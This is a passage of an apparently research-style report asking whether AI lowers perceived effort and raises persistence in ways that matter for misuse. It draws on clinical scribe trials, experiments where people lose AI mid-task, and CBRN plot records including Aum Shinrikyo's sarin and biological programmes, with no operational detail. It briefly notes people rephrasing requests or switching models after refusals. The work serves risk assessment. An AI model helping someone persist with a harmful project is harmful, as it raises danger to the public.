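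Researchers could give people with and without AI the same plan containing a planted error and record who finds it. People with AI might do better because they can ask the model to check the plan, even if they have become less attentive. For misuse, the joint performance of the person and the AI matters more as long as the person keeps access to the AI. The person's own ability to notice errors matters most where the model is wrong or refuses to help.

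## Does a task that feels easier take less work?

A task that feels easier may not take less work. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Several trials of doctors who use AI to write their notes provide better evidence, because they recorded both how long the paperwork took and how hard it felt.

### The NASA Task Load Index

Most of these trials measure perceived effort with the NASA Task Load Index, which has six scales, or a shortened version of it. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) reviewed ratings of ten possible sources of workload from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation.

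| Scale | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and remembering the task took |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took |
| Temporal demand | How rushed they felt |
| Performance | How well they think they did, from good to poor |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt |

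People rate each scale from 0 to 100. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that matters more to what they mean by workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is

workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where r is the rating on each scale and w is its weight. According to NASA's manual, these scores vary much less from person to person than a single rating of overall workload does.

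The result can depend on the weights, however. Suppose AI lowers someone's mental demand from 70 to 50 but raises their frustration from 30 to 50, because they have to check what it wrote. If they gave mental demand a weight of 5 and frustration a weight of 1, their workload score falls by 5.3 points. If those weights are swapped, it rises by 5.3 points. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which in this case would show no change.

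Other studies drop some of the scales. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, a study of 40 clinicians at one institution, used only effort, mental demand and temporal demand. Two studies that report using the index may therefore have measured different things.

The performance scale is a particular problem in AI assistance trials because people who think they failed get a higher workload score. If AI helps someone succeed and their performance rating moves from 80 to 20, the average of the six scales falls by 10 points, even if they worked just as hard.

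In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to averaging the index's ratings into one score. Averaging treats the step from 10 to 20 as equal to the step from 80 to 90, and lets a one-point rise in frustration offset a one-point fall in physical demand, but people's ratings may not work that way. The index can still help detect whether a task has become harder or easier, but it is unclear what a 10% fall in workload would mean.

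Effort ratings also depend on how hard people choose to try. Yeh and Wickens pointed out in *Dissociation of Performance and Subjective Measures of Workload* (1988) that someone who puts more effort into a task may do it better and also report a heavier workload. An AI system that encouraged people to try harder could raise their effort ratings while making them more likely to finish.

### Ratings depend on expectations

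People who call a task hard often mean that it was harder than they expected, and having AI changes what they expect. Suppose that people rate a task as

rating = 50 + demand − expected demand

with everything on a scale from 0 to 100. People without AI expect a demand of 60 and meet one of 70, so they give a rating of 60. People with AI expect 40 and meet 50, so they also give a rating of 60. AI has made the task much easier, but the ratings are the same.

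Something like this could explain why effort ratings barely differed between the groups in Active Site's laboratory trial, and why difficulty ratings did not clearly differ in OpenAI's 2024 trial. But AI may not have made the work easier in either trial, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers can ask people to rate how hard their work feels before the trial and again later, then compare the changes. This corrects for people who always give high ratings, but not for people whose standards shift once they have the AI. In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without AI and rates both. But participants usually know which condition is supposed to feel easier, and may rate it that way.

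Expectations may also affect how much time people think they save. epocrates describes a ten-week pilot in which AI drafted summaries of hospital stays for 11 doctors at Stanford Health Care. TechTarget reports that more than 65% of the clinicians thought they had saved time, and nearly a third estimated that they saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant.

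The gap between reported and measured time savings is sometimes smaller than it looks. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic, while computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or more than an hour over five days. The logs also covered only the heaviest users, whereas everyone answered the survey.

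### AI note-taking for doctors

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note for the doctor to edit. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months from November 2024, a third of them could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third could use its rival Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. The primary endpoint was the time they spent writing each note. In surveys, the physicians also rated their task load on a four-question scale related to the NASA index, scored from 0 to 400.

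A second UCLA trial, in early 2026, gave half of 284 clinicians an AI tool that summarises patients' records. This time task load was the primary endpoint and time was exploratory, according to the trial's registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. The results in the table come from Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), which gives no confidence intervals.

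| AI tool | Change in time, compared with no tool | Change in task load (0 to 400) |
|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | 1.7% less per note (from 9.4% less to 5.9% more) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Nabla | 9.5% less per note (from 17.2% to 1.8% less) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Record summaries | 1.2 seconds less per encounter | −27.4 |

Notes took about four and a half minutes before the first trial, so DAX saved roughly five seconds on each, yet its users' task load scores fell by a tenth of the scale. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their time per note by 41 seconds, compared with 18 seconds in the control group. Their task load scores fell no further than those of DAX users.

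Both scribes also appeared to reduce burnout. Work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, although the interval for Nabla just included zero.

The trial does not rule out that saving time helped make the work feel easier. DAX may have saved as much as 9% of the time, and the intervals for task load are wide. Task load was a secondary endpoint, and Lukac and colleagues say the result needs confirmation in larger trials. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the savings on notes that AI drafted may have been larger than the averages.

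One plausible explanation is that the physicians' load did get lighter, even though they saved little time. The log recorded minutes spent writing, but not the strain of listening to a patient while taking notes, or of remembering the details until evening. A scribe could relieve that strain even if editing its draft took as long as writing a note.

The other possibility is that the ratings reflect enthusiasm for the scribes. The physicians knew whether they had one. According to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, they joined through departmental emails and referrals from leaders. Many therefore probably wanted a scribe, and those in the control group may have been disappointed and rated their work more harshly.

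Enthusiasm is a weaker explanation for the second trial, because clinicians did not much like the tool. More than half had concerns about inaccuracies or other limitations, and on balance they would not have recommended it to colleagues. Saved work is not an obvious explanation either, because clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries, and that share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. Perhaps they used the summaries for the longest records, where summaries helped most, or found it reassuring that a summary was there.

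In other trials, people both felt better and saved time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on 66 health practitioners in Wisconsin who received an AI scribe at randomly assigned times. The scribe saved them about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day, and the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI tool for searching patient records with 20 participants. With the tool, tasks took 37.6% less time and felt less demanding, and experts who did not know which answers had involved it found that quality did not drop.

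Even when a tool saves time and improves how people feel, saving more time may not improve how they feel any further. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 clinicians try two scribes in random order. One saved about three more minutes a day than the other and left clinicians more satisfied, but the two scribes' effects on burnout did not differ meaningfully.

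In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that perceived effort fell with AI scribes, but workload results were mixed or showed an increase with AI that reads scans or issues alerts. One tool for predicting sepsis in children added to clinicians' workload and left them tired of its alerts. Gong and colleagues suggest that AI may replace writing with checking, although none of the studies measured the burden of checking with a validated questionnaire.

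### When less effort means weaker work

Work can also feel easier because people are doing less of it. For *Cognitive Ease at a Cost* (2024), Stadler, Bannert and Sailer asked 91 university students to research whether the nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe and make a recommendation. They randomly assigned each student to use ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort than the Google users but justified their recommendations less well.

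These students were probably right that they had worked less hard. Google users had to choose between sources and reconcile them, and that work seems to have improved their reasoning. A researcher who had recorded only perceived effort would have reported a benefit and missed the weaker reasoning. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and a newer model might supply better arguments. The weaker reasoning matters when an exercise is meant to give students practice in reasoning, but not when someone only wants a working result and the AI's answer is correct.

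### Effort as a cost

Many psychologists treat mental effort as something people will make sacrifices to avoid. Kool, McGuire and colleagues tested this in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010). Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards and made simple judgements about the numbers on them. One deck made them switch between two kinds of judgement much more often. Over six experiments of this general type, people tended to choose the less demanding option, even when they had not noticed the difference. A wish to avoid mistakes or finish sooner did not fully explain the preference.

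Other researchers have measured effort by how much money people will give up to avoid it. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (2013), Westbrook, Kester and Braver offered people money to repeat a memory task, and more money to do a harder version. People often chose the easy version for less money, and gave up more as the alternative became harder.

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people had filled in the NASA index. People generally rated tasks as more unpleasant when they also rated them as requiring more mental effort, and this held across many kinds of tasks and people. But both ratings came from the same questionnaire, so a person in a bad mood might have marked everything high.

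In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose that the feeling of effort reflects what else a person could be doing with the same mental capacity. If so, a task should feel harder at home than in a supervised session without a phone, like the one OpenAI ran for its experts. Ratings from such a session could understate how hard the work would feel to someone working alone.

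Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue in *The Effort Paradox* that people sometimes value effort, pointing out that they climb mountains and do puzzles partly because these are hard. Effort can also make the result seem more valuable. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely found that people who had assembled a storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while people who received one already assembled bid 48 cents. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish what they were making.

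That last result helps to reconcile the two views. If people come to value effort mainly after they succeed, a novice who keeps failing puts in the effort without getting that reward. People who enjoy a challenge are an exception, and AI could put them off by making a task too easy. Some of the Chalmers students stopped attacking the network because taking over its central server had been disappointingly easy.

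### Why feelings could matter for harm

Someone deciding whether to start or continue a harmful project doesn't know how much work it will take. They have to rely on how hard it seems. In a simple model, they go on if

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success they believe they have, V is what success is worth to them, and C is how costly they expect the remaining effort to feel. Suppose V is 100 and p is 20%, so that going on is worth 20 to them. If C is 25, they give up. If AI makes the rest of the project seem easier and C falls to 15, they carry on, even if AI hasn't shortened the work by an hour.

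If the person is capable of finishing, this makes harm more likely, and a trial that measured only hours of work would miss the effect. If they lack something essential, the AI only wastes their time.

An illusion of ease might fade with experience, but METR's developers still believed AI had sped them up after doing about 15 tasks each on average, roughly half of them with AI. Someone who starts a project because AI makes it look easy may also find the first failures more discouraging than someone who expected them. AI could therefore increase both the number of people who start and the share who give up.

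Perceived effort is thus a poor substitute for measured work, since doctors' task load could fall while their hours barely changed. It is more promising as a predictor of who will give up, but the trials of AI for doctors did not test this, because doctors have to write their notes however tiring they find it. Of ten clinicians whom Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed after the Wisconsin trial, nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the scribe, though saying so is much easier than resigning. In UCLA's second trial, clinicians used the AI less and less even though those who had it reported a lighter load, so a lower rating does not guarantee that people will keep using a tool, let alone persist with a task. To find out whether perceived effort predicts giving up, researchers would have to let people quit and see whether those who had found the work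 hardest quit first.

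## Does AI help people keep going?

In the experiments that have tested this most directly, people skipped fewer problems while they had AI, but after losing it they skipped more than people who had never had it. Both results matter for misuse, because some people who mean harm will keep their access to AI and others will lose it.

### Measuring persistence

Researchers have several ways to measure whether people keep working on a task when they are free to stop.

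| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Share of problems that people pass over without answering | Skipping a problem that is too hard can be a sensible use of time |
| Quitting | Whether people abandon the whole task, and when | People rarely quit when researchers pay them to stay |
| Time before stopping | Hours or attempts that people put in before giving up | Nobody knows how long those who succeeded would have kept trying |
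| Returning after failure | Share of people who try again after a failed attempt, and how soon | They may repeat the same mistake |

AI can reduce quitting by making people fail less often, even if it doesn't make anyone more persistent. Suppose 100 people without AI fail 300 times, and 30 of them quit. A similar group with AI fails 150 times, and 15 quit. Half as many people quit with AI, but in both groups one failure in ten makes someone quit. That rate, the q in the earlier model of a six-step project, is a better measure of how willing people are to continue than the total number who quit, though the total still determines how many are left to finish.

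Time before stopping needs a similar correction. Someone who succeeds after two hours might have been willing to work for ten. Researchers can draw a survival curve in which giving up is the event, and censor people when they succeed. This assumes that people who succeed early are about as patient as everyone else.

### What happens when people lose AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people received $2.60 each to work through 15 fraction problems, which took about 13 minutes. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, and they could click a button to skip any problem.

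The researchers randomly gave just over half of these people GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems, which were the same for everyone. Participants knew they would have to do some problems without AI, but not which ones.

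While they had the AI, people solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. On the last three problems, this reversed. The table gives the results for those three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
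| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. This rule and a check for inattentive participants together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI.

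This alone could explain the gap in skipping. Because people were assigned to the AI at random, about 50 of those who had it would probably have been dropped from the analysis if they had worked without it, and about 44 of those 50 stayed in. If these 44 skipped half of the last three problems, and everyone else in the AI group skipped 11%, the group would average 20%, as the researchers found.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone began with three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used only those to decide whom to leave out, removing 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions its members had already seen, and lost it at the same point as the AI group lost theirs, so a sudden change on the screen couldn't explain the results.

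People who had lost the AI still solved fewer problems (P = 0.019), but the gap in skipping shrank to three percentage points and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.24). The data are compatible with anything from about two points less skipping to six points more.

In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The AI group had AI for five questions and then answered three without it. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. Here the AI group skipped significantly more often than the control group (P = 0.008), though it skipped only about 20 questions in total, compared with two or three in the control group. When the researchers left out the AI group's two lowest scorers, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, still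 significantly above the control group's.

Liu and colleagues regard skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability, because wrong guesses weren't penalized. But people probably skip more when they have no idea how to start, and those who had used AI had practiced less. A rough check is to look only at the problems people failed to solve. In the first fractions experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 47% of these, compared with 42% in the control group. The figures were 34% and 30% in the second fractions experiment, and 33% and about 9% in the reading experiment. Much of the extra skipping with fractions may therefore have happened because people found the problems harder, while with reading they seem to have become less willing to try. The check is rough because skipped problems count as failures even when the person could have solved them.

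### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. Another 27% had used it for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the last three problems, the people who had asked for answers skipped 13% and those who had asked for hints skipped 5%.

People chose how to use the AI, so the results don't show that asking for answers weakens persistence or that asking for hints protects it. Someone who mainly wanted to collect the payment and leave would probably ask for answers while the AI was there and skip problems once it was gone. The two groups did about equally well on the opening problems, but performance on three easy problems is a poor guide to who will give up on a hard one.

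The people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89% of the last problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Nearly everyone in both groups had worked unaided, so the AI can hardly explain the difference. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Liu and colleagues accept that this part of their analysis does not establish causes. To establish them, researchers would have to randomly assign some people an AI that gives only hints.

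People sometimes do better after using AI. In a randomised experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 334 university students studied for a test that rewarded good results. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook. Students who had the tutor throughout also did better than those who had to read on their own first. The reward gave these students a reason to learn, while the people solving fractions earned the same whatever they learned. Someone who expects to need a skill later may use AI differently from someone who wants to finish a list of problems.

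### Keeping access, refusals and bans

People skipped less in the first part of each experiment, which is the more relevant part for someone who means harm and keeps their access to AI. However, the AI in these experiments always had the right answer, and getting it took seconds. On a project that takes months, a model is sometimes wrong, and the person still has to do some work by hand. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether AI keeps people going through repeated failure.

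The last three problems are more relevant when an AI provider bans someone. The ban might leave that person less persistent than if they had never used AI, but its effect would also depend on when it came. As an invented example, suppose a project takes a year, and the chance of quitting each month is 10% for people who have never had AI, 5% for people who have it, and 15% for people who have lost it.

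| Access to AI | Still working after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Never | 28% |
| Throughout | 54% |
| Lost after 2 months | 18% |
| Lost after 6 months | 28% |
| Lost after 10 months | 43% |

Banning AI early makes this person less likely to last the year than if they had never had it, whereas a late ban comes after AI has already helped them through most of the project. The example assumes that the discouragement lasts for months, which nobody has shown. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

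People who lose one AI system can also look for another. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of the month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy and three nearby countries. Experienced developers in Italy produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine tasks. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block. Tentative signs suggested that Italians were getting round the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and other AI tools remained available.

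*Beyond Code* (2025) instead found that the productivity of users in Italy immediately fell by 8.7%, and warns that such workarounds make estimates of the ban's effect too small. Neither study measured whether people gave up on a project. But a banned person who finds another model within a day is better described as having kept access.

A model may help with most of a project and refuse only the most dangerous steps, which could be where the person most needs help. That person might rephrase the request, try another model, attempt the step alone or quit. In RAND's hacking trial, some people made several further attempts after a refusal, but they were taking part in an organised exercise. The fraction and reading experiments gave people no way to get the AI back, so they can't be used to predict what someone would do after a refusal.

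### Students who were free to ignore AI

*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a free online programming course that students could leave at any time. Partway through the course, the researchers offered a chatbot based on GPT-4 by email to 3,581 randomly chosen students out of 5,831 active ones. Later, 44.1% of the students offered the chatbot took an optional four-hour exam, compared with 48.4% of the others. The share who completed the sixth week's homework was also 4.6 percentage points lower among those offered the chatbot.

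Only 14.2% of the students with access used the chatbot before the exam, and 62% of those users took the exam. If the offer affected only users, it must have lowered their exam participation by about 30 points, from 93%. A starting rate that high is hard to believe when fewer than half of the control group took the exam. The announcement itself probably discouraged some students. It presented GPT-4 as a tool that can make programming easier, so some may have decided that programming was less worth learning. It also warned that using the tool could harm their learning.

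The offer may also have helped some students persist. Among 180 students from the countries with the lowest scores for health, education and living standards, 42.3% of those with access took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without. This difference was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

A trial at the University of Maryland found much larger declines. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues report on 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly chose which instructors would add an AI tutor to their course websites. The tutor used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructors had selected.

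Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not significant at the 5% level. Participation on the course website (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) was 0.90 standard deviations lower in the same-course comparison. Students were also active on fewer days.

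The main criticism is that few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one. If all of the harm had come from the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations and their participation by 6, which is not credible.

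The tutor might have affected students who never opened it. The pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026) reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that grades also fell among non-users. One explanation mentioned there is that the tutor's presence may have made using AI seem more acceptable. Students could then have turned to other chatbots, which were available to both groups.

Differences between instructors are another possible explanation. The trial randomly assigned 30 instructors rather than their 2,379 students, and students in the same class share the same teaching and grading. If differences between instructors account for a tenth of the variation in grades, the trial is about as informative as one that randomly assigned 270 students individually. An instructor who set fewer online quizzes could also lower recorded participation without making any student less willing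 to work. Comparing similar courses reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has held off on offering the tutor more widely.

The trial is better evidence of what happens when an institution offers AI than of how AI affects its users, because most students ignored it for the whole semester. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* also reports that many students don't engage with AI tutors. A short experiment that puts a chatbot beside every problem can't show this lack of engagement.

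Participation on a website is also an imperfect measure of persistence. A student who asks the tutor when something is due instead of looking it up has not given up, although this can't explain why students skip quizzes or assignments. A student who ignores the discussion board may still finish the course.

*Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes one instructor's experiment with two classes, one that allowed AI and one that banned it. Students in the class that allowed AI reported better attendance and did better on in-class activities, but their grades were no higher. The class that banned AI met in the morning, so the time of day might explain the difference in attendance.

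### How pay and schedules hide quitting

Of the 8,762 people admitted to the free programming course, a third were not active after the first week. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only 16% left early or missed too many sessions. The two groups differed in many ways, but the trial's hourly pay and fixed timetable probably explain much of the gap.

Suppose that another four-hour session feels as bad as losing $60 to someone without AI and $40 to someone with it, and that the hope of succeeding is worth $50 to both. If neither is paid, only the person with AI continues. If researchers pay each of them $80 a session, both continue, so their attendance records are identical even though AI still makes the work feel easier by the same amount.

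A bonus for finishing has a similar effect, which grows as less work remains before the person is paid. A schedule also helps, because people don't have to decide each day whether to start again, somebody notices if they are missing, and they know when the work will end.

Some evidence from schools suggests that schedules matter. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used an AI tutor during daily maths sessions that were already timetabled. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Students often use learning software much less when it is left up to them. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a rule of thumb among education researchers that only about 5% of students use it as directed. Harvard researchers scheduled and supervised the home sessions in a test of their own AI tutor,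 and KQED noted that it was unclear whether students would use it regularly on their own.

Pay can also make people give up more readily. In the fraction experiments, people who left early would have risked their payment, but they could skip problems and finish sooner for the same money. Researchers could therefore observe skipping while few people had reason to drop out. The arrangement may also have made skipping more common than it would be among people who cared about the result.

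AI may still affect people who have less reason to stay, even when a paid trial finds equal dropout, as Active Site's did. Someone working secretly on a harmful project has to buy the materials, can't easily ask friends for help and may fear getting caught. These are all reasons to quit, so there would be more quitting for AI to prevent. A chatbot might also be the person's only source of help or encouragement.

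A paid trial is a better model of a criminal group that pays its members, or of someone so committed that they would almost never quit. AI can do little to make such people more persistent, so it adds to the danger mainly by making their attempts quicker or more likely to work.

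## Do harmful projects fail because people give up or because they lack knowledge?

The case for measuring persistence depends on how often harmful projects end because people give up, which seems to vary by type of harm. Some people who run small cybercrime services know how to do the work but leave because it bores them. The cult behind the largest known terrorist biological weapons programme kept trying for years and still failed.

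### How projects end

| How a project ends | What happens | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Never started | Someone considers it and decides against it | The project may look easier |
| Abandoned | Someone starts, then loses hope or interest | They may fail less often or mind failure less |
| Technical failure | People keep trying, but nothing works | AI may supply what they don't know, or mislead them |
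| Lack of materials or money | They can't get or afford what they need | Probably little |
| Quarrels | Members of a group fall out or leave | One person may need fewer helpers |
| Discovery | Police find out in time | A faster project leaves less time for this |

The causes of failure overlap. A group that runs out of money after a year of failed experiments has failed technically and financially, and its members may also have lost heart. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the same people would eventually have succeeded if they had kept going with the same knowledge and resources. If so, the project failed because they gave up; otherwise, they lacked something besides persistence.

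Most terrorists never start on an unconventional weapon, and difficulty is only one of the reasons. The disincentives listed in the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) include the belief that such weapons are too hard to develop, fear of reprisals, fear of self-harm, the loss of supporters, and the fact that terrorists can usually pursue their goals without them. AI that made the work easier would leave most of these disincentives in place.

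### Why records miss the people who quit

POICN is the largest public database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, compiles it from open sources. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, describe 517 events from 1990 to 2017. According to Breiger (2016), the database distinguishes proto-plots (early signs of interest), plots, attempts to acquire an agent, and attempted or actual use.

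The National Academies count about 400 chemical weapons incidents between 1990 and 2020, and somebody used a chemical in about half of them. Most of the perpetrators acquired an agent and made some sort of weapon. This seems to suggest that people who start such projects usually make substantial progress, but the task was often fairly easy, since at least 90 of the roughly 200 uses involved widely available toxic industrial chemicals.

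The database also has very few early-stage cases. Besides the 400 incidents, the National Academies mention only 11 chemical proto-plots, such as somebody having a weapons manual or hiring a specialist. It would be strange if 200 attacks had grown out of so few early signs of interest. Far more people probably considered an attack and left no trace.

Two other patterns support the same conclusion. In 76 incidents nobody knows who was responsible, and 58 of those (76%) reached use, compared with about 44% of the rest. An unidentified person usually comes to notice only by carrying out an attack. The share reaching use also varies by chemical. All 24 recorded incidents with butyric acid, a foul-smelling industrial chemical, reached use, but only 4 of the 20 with the nerve agent sarin did. People who plan to use butyric acid surely change their minds sometimes, but police and journalists have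 little reason to record those cases.

At a conference reported by START, Binder said that a high proportion of known plots came to light through chance encounters with police, and relatively few through informants or undercover agents. Someone who quits after a month has had little time for such an encounter.

Records of harmful projects could greatly understate how often people give up. In an invented example, suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 800 are abandoned, 150 fail for technical reasons and 50 lead to an attempted attack. If researchers learn of 1% of the abandoned projects, 20% of the technical failures and all of the attempted attacks, they record 8 abandoned projects, 30 technical failures and 50 attempted attacks. Abandoned projects then make up about 9% of the researchers' records but 80% of all projects.

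Even when a failed plot is on record, researchers may not separate quitting from technical failure. Clark and Guarrieri (2021), in *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process*, used POICN to estimate the stage at which plots end. They counted groups that could not produce a working weapon as having abandoned the plot, reasoning that these groups had no way to continue. That is reasonable for a model of stages, but it means their figure for abandonment includes both groups that quit and groups that failed technically.

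The database also leaves out many of the people most likely to quit. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, it so far covers only people with ideological motives, which excludes people with private grudges. The National Academies report that about 55% of perpetrators acted alone when those without an ideology are included. At the other extreme, the Islamic State group accounts for 31 of the roughly 200 chemical uses. START (2025) warns against lumping such insurgents together with terrorists.

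Among the perpetrators of chemical incidents that POICN identifies, 28 of 78 organisations used a chemical agent at least once, compared with 8 of 38 individuals. Individuals may give up more readily, know less or have less money. Many organisations also made several attempts, which gave them more chances to succeed.

Plots last long enough for people to lose interest. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) put the average at 270 days, after correcting for biases in how the data arise. If 10% of plotters quit each month, only 39% would last that long. But this kind of statistical correction can't recover plots that nobody heard about, so the true rate of quitting remains unknown.

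### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented group that did not give up. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) is based mainly on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, also draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it believed was a biological weapon from trucks, and apparently harmed nobody. It tried a different agent in 1992 and 1993, then returned to the first, and failed each time.

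Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. He adds that even if it had, several later obstacles would probably have stopped it. Persisting longer with the same knowledge would therefore have achieved little.

The cult was also bad at learning from its mistakes. Members released its first product even though it had shown no toxic effect in tests on mice. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to get groups like his to waste their time.

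Aum Shinrikyo kept working on chemical weapons despite accidents and failures, and it eventually succeeded. The cult first killed eight people in a sarin attack, then killed 13 and injured more than 6,000 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Fox News reports that Danzig compared such groups to people playing Russian roulette, because they can keep pulling the trigger until they reach a loaded chamber.

In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a study published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Danzig attributes the difference between the two programmes to the kind of skill they required. He says that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult had much the same money and determination in both programmes, but succeeded only in the one for which it had the skills. This is good evidence that lack of knowledge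 can be the main barrier, although the programmes may have differed in other ways that affected the outcome.

The cult's problems came from its organisation as well as its poor skills, according to the study observations reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). The leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which protected the secret but cut them off from people with better skills. The hierarchy also gave control to some people who judged the programmes badly. Police pressure hindered the work too, even though the police were remarkably lax. When officers arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

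Aum is a poor guide to how often people quit, because its members could hardly leave. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed dissidents, and members who had taken part in earlier crimes had strong reasons to stay. This made quitting rarer than it would otherwise have been, much as paying participants does in a trial. Aum shows what can happen when a group perseveres, but it would not be famous if it had stopped in 1990, and nobody knows how many other groups did stop.

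The cult's history also makes it harder to say what counts as giving up, because the cult kept its aim when it came to rely on chemical weapons instead of biological ones. An AI system that had kept the cult working on biology for longer might even have delayed the sarin attacks.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

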